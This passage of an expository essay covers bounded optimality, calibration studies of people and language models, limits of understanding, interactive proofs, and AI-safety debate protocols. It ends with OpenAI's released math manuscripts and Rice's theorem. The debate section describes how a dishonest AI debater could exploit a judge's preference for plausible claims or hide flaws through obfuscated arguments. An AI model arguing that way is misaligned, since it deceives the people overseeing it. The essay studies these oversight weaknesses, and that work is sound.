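where V is the expected value of what happens when M runs l. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs, a number with more than 20 million digits. At least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess, including how it uses its clock. Bounded optimality is therefore always attainable, unlike perfect rationality.

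In one theorem, Russell and Subramanian consider a machine with several procedures for the same task. Each procedure takes t seconds and gives an answer of quality q. The machine runs a list of procedures and uses the best answer, and its score is the quality of that answer minus c for each second of total running time. They prove that the best program is the single procedure with the highest value of q − c × t, because removing every procedure except the one with the best answer saves time without lowering the quality.

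Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads addresses and sorts letters. In their model, a neural network that runs for t seconds reads an address correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59, 83, 93 and 97 per cent for one to four seconds. With a penalty of 5 percentage points per second, the three-second network is best, and with a penalty of 20, the two-second one is. The designers choose the network in advance, so the machine does not have to decide during use whether to compute for longer.

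When the deadline is unpredictable, the machine may do better by running a quick network first and then slower ones, so it has an answer whenever the next letter arrives. In one simulation, the best sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware.

Extra speed can partly make up for not knowing the deadline. A *universal program* runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, and so on. For any deadline, this series includes a program designed for that deadline or one at most twice as long, and running the earlier programs first at most doubles the time again. So on a machine four times as fast, the universal program does at least as well as the best program for the actual deadline does on the original machine. But if there is no deadline and each second of delay makes an answer less valuable, the universal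 program still needs a threshold for how good an answer must be before it stops.

Bounded optimality moves the regress from the agent to its designer, who has to search the same enormous set of programs and also has limited time. This still helps, because the designer can search before the agent has to act and use the result for many decisions. An arbitrarily large finite computer could find the best program by testing them all, if someone had specified the environments, the measure of success and how long the agent would run. Russell and Subramanian find optimal programs only for simple machines and expect harder cases to depend heavily on learning.

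### How well do people know their limits?

Deciding when to stop also depends on knowing how likely we are to be right. People are *well calibrated* if they are right about 70 per cent of the time when they are 70 per cent confident. In 1977, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff showed people children's drawings and asked them whether each drawing came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53 per cent of the time, but their average confidence was 68 per cent. Many later studies have also found this *hard–easy effect*, in which people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on very easy ones.

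The errors are larger when people have to give a range. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges they were 98 per cent sure contained the right answer. Of 1,000 right answers, about 20 should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did.

Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues reported in 1991 that the overconfidence disappeared when they asked people to compare randomly chosen German cities, which suggests that other researchers had picked too many questions with surprising answers. This explanation works less well for the ranges people give, which remain too narrow in many studies. People can also learn to be well calibrated from prompt feedback. Weather forecasters who find out the next day whether it rained give probabilities that match the frequency of rain quite closely.

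### Can language models predict their own success?

Researchers can ask a language model how likely it is to complete a task and then set it the task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, did this with 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete. They measured this ability by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. Newer and more capable models were generally no better at this, although Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

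In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts in a row. Completing a task earned a dollar and failing cost a dollar, and the researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. A perfect predictor would earn 50 cents per contract on average. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half, which raised its profit. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling which tasks it could do. The models' choices were roughly rational given their predictions, so their losses came mainly from overconfidence.

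*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model judges its chances better after doing the work, using 100 difficult software tasks. One agent did the task, and another built on the same model estimated the probability of success, either before the work began or after inspecting the result.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
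|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before seeing the work than after, though the differences are small and could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewer more confident. In one case, the estimated chance of success rose from 45 to 82 per cent after the reviewer saw a solution that didn't work. Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. But with GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, so lowering all the estimates afterwards would have worked at least as well.

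Doubts during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 37 per cent halfway and 17 per cent at three quarters, but it fell at least as far on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed. An agent that gave up when its estimate dropped would have abandoned many attempts that went on to succeed. Confidence doesn't always fall this much. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports an average confidence of 77 per cent halfway through long tasks and 65 per cent at the end, though only 31 per cent of the tasks succeeded.

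*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a leading open model, GLM-5.2, with two much smaller ones on 100 tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. Each model's average prediction is approximately its success rate plus the overconfidence the paper reports.

| Model | Actual success | Average prediction | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
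| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points |

The strongest model makes the highest predictions, but it is the least overconfident because it succeeds more often. A model that predicted 80 per cent for every task would also seem to judge itself better as its abilities improved. On a harder set of tasks, all three models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell.

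Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether models can recognise successful attempts. They gave each model 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at every task and asked it to pick one. A random pick would succeed 42 per cent of the time and a perfect judge 85 per cent. GLM-5.2 reached 65 per cent and the smaller models 54 to 55 per cent. More attempts therefore help a model less if it can't tell which ones worked.

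Models judge some of their limits more accurately than others. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to list everything they knew about a topic and found that large enough models had a sense of how much they knew. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that, across 12 models, self-assessments predicted success better on factual recall than on multi-step reasoning.

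Better predictions may also reflect knowledge of AI systems in general. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), leading models did not describe their own behaviour detectably more accurately than smaller models described theirs. When the leading models made predictions from the test questions, their predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as the leading models' own.

### Do models think longer about harder problems?

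Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they have to decide when to stop. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that these models tend to reason too long about simple problems and too little about complex ones. As reasoning gets longer, accuracy often rises and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which models used 225 per cent more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones, and switched between lines of thought far more often. The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, because hard problems can lead to both.

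*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) cuts a model's reasoning off after each step and asks for an answer. It defines a problem's difficulty for that model as the shortest amount of reasoning that produces the right answer. Any reasoning after that point is unnecessary, and it is harmful if the model changes its answer to a wrong one. Finding this point requires already knowing the right answer, so the model can't use it to decide when to stop.

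*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models used fewer tokens to solve tasks within their reach on four of six benchmarks. Training can make a model adjust its effort to a question's difficulty. The image-reasoning model in *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) wrote its shortest reasoning on easy questions and its longest on hard ones.

However, "hard" here meant questions that both this model and an earlier one got wrong, so the model thought longest about questions it still got wrong. By the value of computation, the model should think longest where more thought is most likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one, and give up early on problems it can't solve, which it would have to recognise in advance.

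## Can people understand or check a mind with far more computation than theirs?

Someone who depends on a far more powerful mind can try to understand how it reaches its conclusions, or can just check them. Checking is often much easier. For example, we can check the factors of a long number by multiplying them, without knowing how they were found. Vinge's principle implies that we shouldn't expect to predict such a mind's exact choices, but it doesn't determine how much of the mind's thinking we could follow.

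### Could some subjects be closed to human minds?

Rats can learn many mazes, but the linguist Noam Chomsky points out that they can't learn one where the correct turn is right at every prime-numbered junction and left at the others. They have no concept of a prime number, so more practice wouldn't help. Chomsky expects people to have similar gaps. Children learn a language quickly from little evidence because their minds consider only certain kinds of grammar, and the same bias makes other kinds very hard to learn. If a similar bias limits the scientific theories people can form, some true theories may be beyond them. Chomsky calls the questions people can hope to answer "problems" and the rest "mysteries".

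In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that consciousness is a mystery of this sort. He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never produce a concept of that property. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness. We can't find this property by introspection, which shows us our experiences but not our brains, or by looking at a brain, where we see only things arranged in space. We can also invent concepts to explain what we see, but McGinn thinks these always resemble what they explain, as the idea of a molecule resembles that of a visible lump. He concludes that we can't form a concept of the property that explains consciousness, although a different kind of mind might find it unremarkable.

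The claim about invented concepts is the weak step. Physicists arrived at the idea of a quantum state even though it doesn't resemble anything they have seen.

Wolpert's *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) extends the worry to all of science and mathematics. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't answer questions about physics and doesn't know what a question is. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality might require something that people can't conceive of but that is as basic as questions and answers. He sets aside limits like those in Gödel's theorems, because people can describe what the theorems rule out.

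Wolpert's suspicion rests partly on biology. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution should have given people little more intelligence than they needed to survive. He also applies a standard statistical rule for extrapolating from past cases. None of the billions of other species could understand all of physical reality, so by this rule humans very likely can't either. Wolpert admits that this argument is crude, and the same rule would have made it equally unlikely that humans could learn algebra.

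Wolpert observes that every mathematical proof, like every sentence of human language, is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. He doubts that reality just happens to fit the form people use to talk to each other. Mathematicians do study infinitely long sentences, but they do it in finite textbooks, which in his view only refer to such sentences. He suggests that we may one day be able to ask our successors, including AI systems, what we have missed. But an AI on a digital computer also works with finite strings. It might form concepts that people can't, but if some truths can't be put into finite strings at all, the AI couldn't express them either.

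Dennett replied to Chomsky and McGinn in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that people understand questions about consciousness, whereas a monkey can't understand questions about electrons and so isn't puzzled by them. Language lets people combine old ideas into an unlimited number of new ones. They also think with notation, diagrams and computers, so Dennett considers it a mistake to judge human understanding by what an unaided brain can do. He adds that a group of scientists can understand something that none of them understands completely.

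This is a good reply to the comparison with rats, although being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand the answer. It doesn't answer Wolpert, who is concerned with things we can't ask about. Wolpert accepts that we may never settle whether such things exist. Since nobody can give an example, the possibility is no reason to stop trying to understand any particular thing, such as how an AI system works.

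### Is understanding thinking an endless task?

Kaarel Hänni, an AI alignment researcher, argues in a series of notes from 2025 that there will always be more left to understand than we have understood, though he doesn't claim that any part of thinking is beyond our understanding. He calls a task an *infinite endeavour* if, after any finite amount of progress, more remains to be done than has been done.

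Hänni measures progress by importance and novelty. Pressing a button every day forever isn't an infinite endeavour, because it soon involves nothing new. A task with infinitely many parts may not be an infinite endeavour either. If the parts have importance 1, ½, ¼ and so on, their total importance is 2, and the first ten parts account for more than 99.9 per cent of it.

His argument goes from mathematics to thinking in three steps.

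1. Mathematics is an infinite endeavour. However much mathematicians have proved, the theorems and concepts they haven't found yet will matter more.
2. Learning how to do mathematics is therefore infinite too. Mathematicians study concepts such as vector spaces, but they also use them as tools for thinking, so an endless supply of important concepts is an endless supply of better methods.
3. Mathematicians don't use a special kind of thinking that differs from everyone else's. Learning how to think well must then be at least as large a task as learning how to do mathematics.

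If this is right, looking for the theory of intelligence is like looking for one grand theorem that completes mathematics. Hänni admits that he asserts the first step with little justification. The conclusion also depends on what we want, since someone who cares about only one theorem is done with mathematics once it is proved.

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI alignment, replied that a short and understandable learning algorithm could find all these concepts and methods by itself. He thinks human genes build such an algorithm into the brain. The algorithm may have many adjustable settings, and no choice of settings will be best for everything, but this needn't matter much. AlphaZero became far better than people at chess and Go even though nobody found its ideal settings.

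Hänni answered that knowing such an algorithm might explain very little. The laws of physics, with a suitable starting state, eventually produced living things, but someone who knows only those laws doesn't understand evolution. People also acquire new ways of learning as they grow up, such as language. An exhaustive search through all strings of symbols would eventually find every proof, but we wouldn't call it intelligent, so an algorithm's speed also matters.

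Even a complete description of something simple can leave a lot to understand. One of Hänni's examples is the cube. A cube can be rotated onto itself in 24 ways, and there are also 24 ways to put four objects in order. The numbers match because a cube has four long diagonals, and each rotation puts them in a different order. Someone could know the position of every corner without noticing this.

Byrnes and Hänni can both be right, because Byrnes is describing what generates the knowledge and Hänni is describing the knowledge itself. For example, a short program can list all the theorems of Peano arithmetic. We can understand everything about that program and still know almost nothing about which theorems it will print or why they matter.

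If Byrnes is right, people could have a complete theory of how a system learns, which might explain why it becomes capable and how its training shapes its goals, but they would still have to study what it had learned. If Hänni is right, even the way a powerful system learns will keep changing, so a theory of its original algorithm will cover less and less of what it does.

In his note *alignment is infinite*, Hänni applies this to alignment. He thinks particular problems are finite, such as creating one system that is smarter than humanity and safe to create, but that keeping things going well while minds improve indefinitely is an infinite endeavour. New ways of thinking bring new dangers that are hard to study in advance, just as someone in 1900 could hardly have prepared for the internet. He therefore doubts plans in which AI systems "solve alignment" once and for all. His doubt seems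 fair, but designers may not need a permanent solution if they only want to know whether a given system will do a given thing.

### How a weak verifier can test an unlimited prover

In 1985 computer scientists began to study *interactive proofs*, in which a *verifier* with limited computing time questions a *prover* with unlimited computing power. The verifier may choose its questions at random. A good protocol lets an honest prover convince the verifier of any true claim, but gives any prover only a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one, however much computation the prover has.

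The best-known example concerns graphs, meaning networks of numbered dots joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the dots of one turns it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by supplying the renumbering. It is less obvious how to show that no renumbering works, because 50 dots can be renumbered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways, more than the verifier can try. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found that the following game is enough.

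1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick graph A or graph B.
2. It renumbers the dots of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to answer which graph it came from.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, only one of them matches the renumbered copy, and a prover with enough computing power can always find out which. If they are isomorphic, a random renumbering of A looks exactly like a random renumbering of B. The copy contains no information about the coin toss, so even a hypercomputer would be right only half the time. The chance that a cheating prover survives twenty rounds is

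```
(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576
```

which is less than one in a million.

The verifier already knows the right answer to every question it asks. It ends up with strong evidence that the graphs differ but learns nothing about how they differ. The protocol works only if the prover can't see the coin.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, as well as questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game, on boards of any size, if the number of moves grows only polynomially with the size of the board.

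Shamir built on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, which turns logic into algebra. A small example shows how it exposes a false claim. The formula "x or y" is true for three of the four combinations of true and false, but suppose the prover claims that it is true for all four. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, we can replace the formula with f(x, y) = x + y − xy, which is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The prover is then claiming that the four values of f add up to 4.

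1. The verifier asks for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) as an expression in x. The correct expression is x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To defend its claim, the prover has to send something else, such as 2x + 1, whose values add up to 4.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's expression gives 11, so it must now defend the claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 11. The true sum is 6.
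3. The verifier asks for f(5, y) as an expression in y. The prover has to lie again and sends y + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11.
4. The verifier picks y = 3, for which the prover's expression gives 8. It works out f(5, 3) = 5 + 3 − 15 = −7 for itself and catches the prover.

The verifier never needs to know the correct expressions. It only has to calculate one value of f at the end. Random numbers catch the lie because two different straight lines meet at most once, so a false expression almost never agrees with the true one at a random point. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds. (Longer formulas give curves instead of straight lines, and the verifier has to pick its random numbers from a larger range.)

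With two provers, the verifier can question them separately and compare their answers. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues studied provers who can't communicate but share entangled quantum particles, whose measurements can be correlated in ways that shared notes don't allow. They proved that MIP* = RE, where MIP* is the class of problems that a verifier can check with such provers, and RE is the class of problems for which some program eventually confirms every "yes" answer. RE includes the halting problem, so the provers could convince a verifier that a program halts, in a time that depends on the program's length and not on how long it runs. But no protocol of this kind can verify that a program runs forever for every program that does. If the six-state machine Antihydra halts, two such provers could convince us, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a similar proof if it never does.

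### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei borrowed the idea of a weak verifier in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers to a question in front of a human judge. Rewarding each system for winning gives it an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

Irving and his co-authors compared judging a debate between two AIs to watching a board game. A spectator who can't search through all possible games can still watch two perfect players and see who wins. Similarly, a judge with polynomial time could in principle settle any question in PSPACE by listening to two perfect debaters. Without a debate, the judge could check only answers to questions in NP. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4 per cent of the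 digits when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose them.

The theorem assumes that the judge can check the last step of the argument without error. This is easy when the last step is a position on a board. But if the question is whether a new law would make people better off, the debate may end with a claim about what people value or how they would react, and no formal rule determines who is right. The judge may prefer whichever claim sounds better, and debaters rewarded for winning will learn to exploit this.

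It also assumes that an honest debater can find the flaw in a dishonest argument, which may take far more computation than making the argument. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. To support this, it divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A fast test can show the honest debater that the number is not prime, but not which range contains a factor. If the rules require the honest debater to identify a false claim about a range, it has to factor the number. Researchers call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

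In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate*, which reduces this problem. A prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw in an argument. If an argument has a thousand steps and one is probably wrong, the estimator can give each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct. If the prover doesn't know which step is wrong either, it can't show that any of these estimates is too high or too low. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion.

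The guarantee requires arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion. The argument with a thousand steps is unstable, because raising each estimate from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent raises the chance that all the steps are correct from 37 to 90 per cent. An honest prover needs a stable argument, and nobody has shown that every true claim has one. The new protocol removes an unfair demand on the honest debater, but it doesn't help a judge who can't recognise a correct answer to the final small question, or supply rules for questions that have none.

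### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics has formal rules, so it should be the easiest place to check a more powerful mind. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claims, including a solution to the free group factor problem, which had been open since the 1940s.

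Proofs written for the proof assistant Lean cover about 42 per cent of the main results, a figure that Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave in late November. For these results, a computer has checked that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Unlike an interactive proof, this check needs no coin tosses, because the whole argument is already written down. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, since a correct proof of a theorem about the wrong definition would also pass. Lean also can't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out.

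Readers have to check the other results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

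News reports disagree about whether independent mathematicians had confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had, but International Business Times reports that the group had not endorsed them. The International Business Times report fits the other evidence better, since a group that had checked everything would probably have found the wrong sign. Outsiders also can't check how the model produced its results. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, and Sutherland advises treating claims that a single AI agent solved a problem from one prompt as unverified until others can use the model. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

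Infobae reports that a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't understand the OpenAI manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile had a better impression of the manuscripts he looked at, at least of how they cite other people's work. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians who advise the company call the release "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, and plans to pay for workshops where mathematicians can work on understanding the major results.

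People can probably understand this kind of mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI claims in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that this work has already inspired further developments in mathematics, which would be hard to explain if nobody had understood it. Experts may come to understand many of the 722 manuscripts one at a time. But for now, people have good reason to believe some of the theorems without knowing why they are true, and nobody seems to understand the collection as a whole.

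Even a complete set of Lean proofs would show only that the theorems are correct, not how the model would respond to a different request.

### Can we read a program's behaviour off its code?

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can predict what a system will do by inspecting its code. *Rice's theorem* covers every property of what a program does, rather than how it is written, that some programs have and others don't. One example is never printing the word "attack". No program can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. The proof uses the halting problem.

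1. Suppose a checker can always determine whether a program will ever print "attack".
2. Choose any program p. Write a new program that first runs p without showing its output and then prints "attack".
3. The new program prints "attack" if p halts, and never prints it if p runs forever.
4. By inspecting the new program, the checker would determine whether p halts. Turing proved that no program can do this for every p, so there is no such checker.

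A faster computer wouldn't help. A halting oracle could settle this question, but not every question about what a program does. For example, it couldn't always determine whether a program prints "attack" infinitely often, which is as hard as determining whether a beeping machine ever beeps for the last time.

Despite Rice's theorem, we can still prove things about particular programs. A checker that is allowed to answer "I can't tell" can be right whenever it gives a definite answer. We can then run only the programs it approves, and ask programmers to write programs it can approve, though we will also reject some harmless ones.

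In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. They designed the code and the proof together, and avoided features that would have made the proof too difficult. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. A computer checked the proof, which assumes, among other things, that the hardware works correctly.

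Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single calculation by a neural network of fixed size, because the network takes a fixed number of steps to turn an input into an output. An arbitrarily large finite computer could check the network by trying every possible input. But Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that, for a common type of network, checking even simple properties is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in NP. They did verify some properties of networks that advise pilots how to avoid collisions, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons, far fewer than a modern language model. They could also specify exactly what a network should recommend when another aircraft approached from a given direction, whereas nobody has written a comparable specification of harmlessness for a language model.
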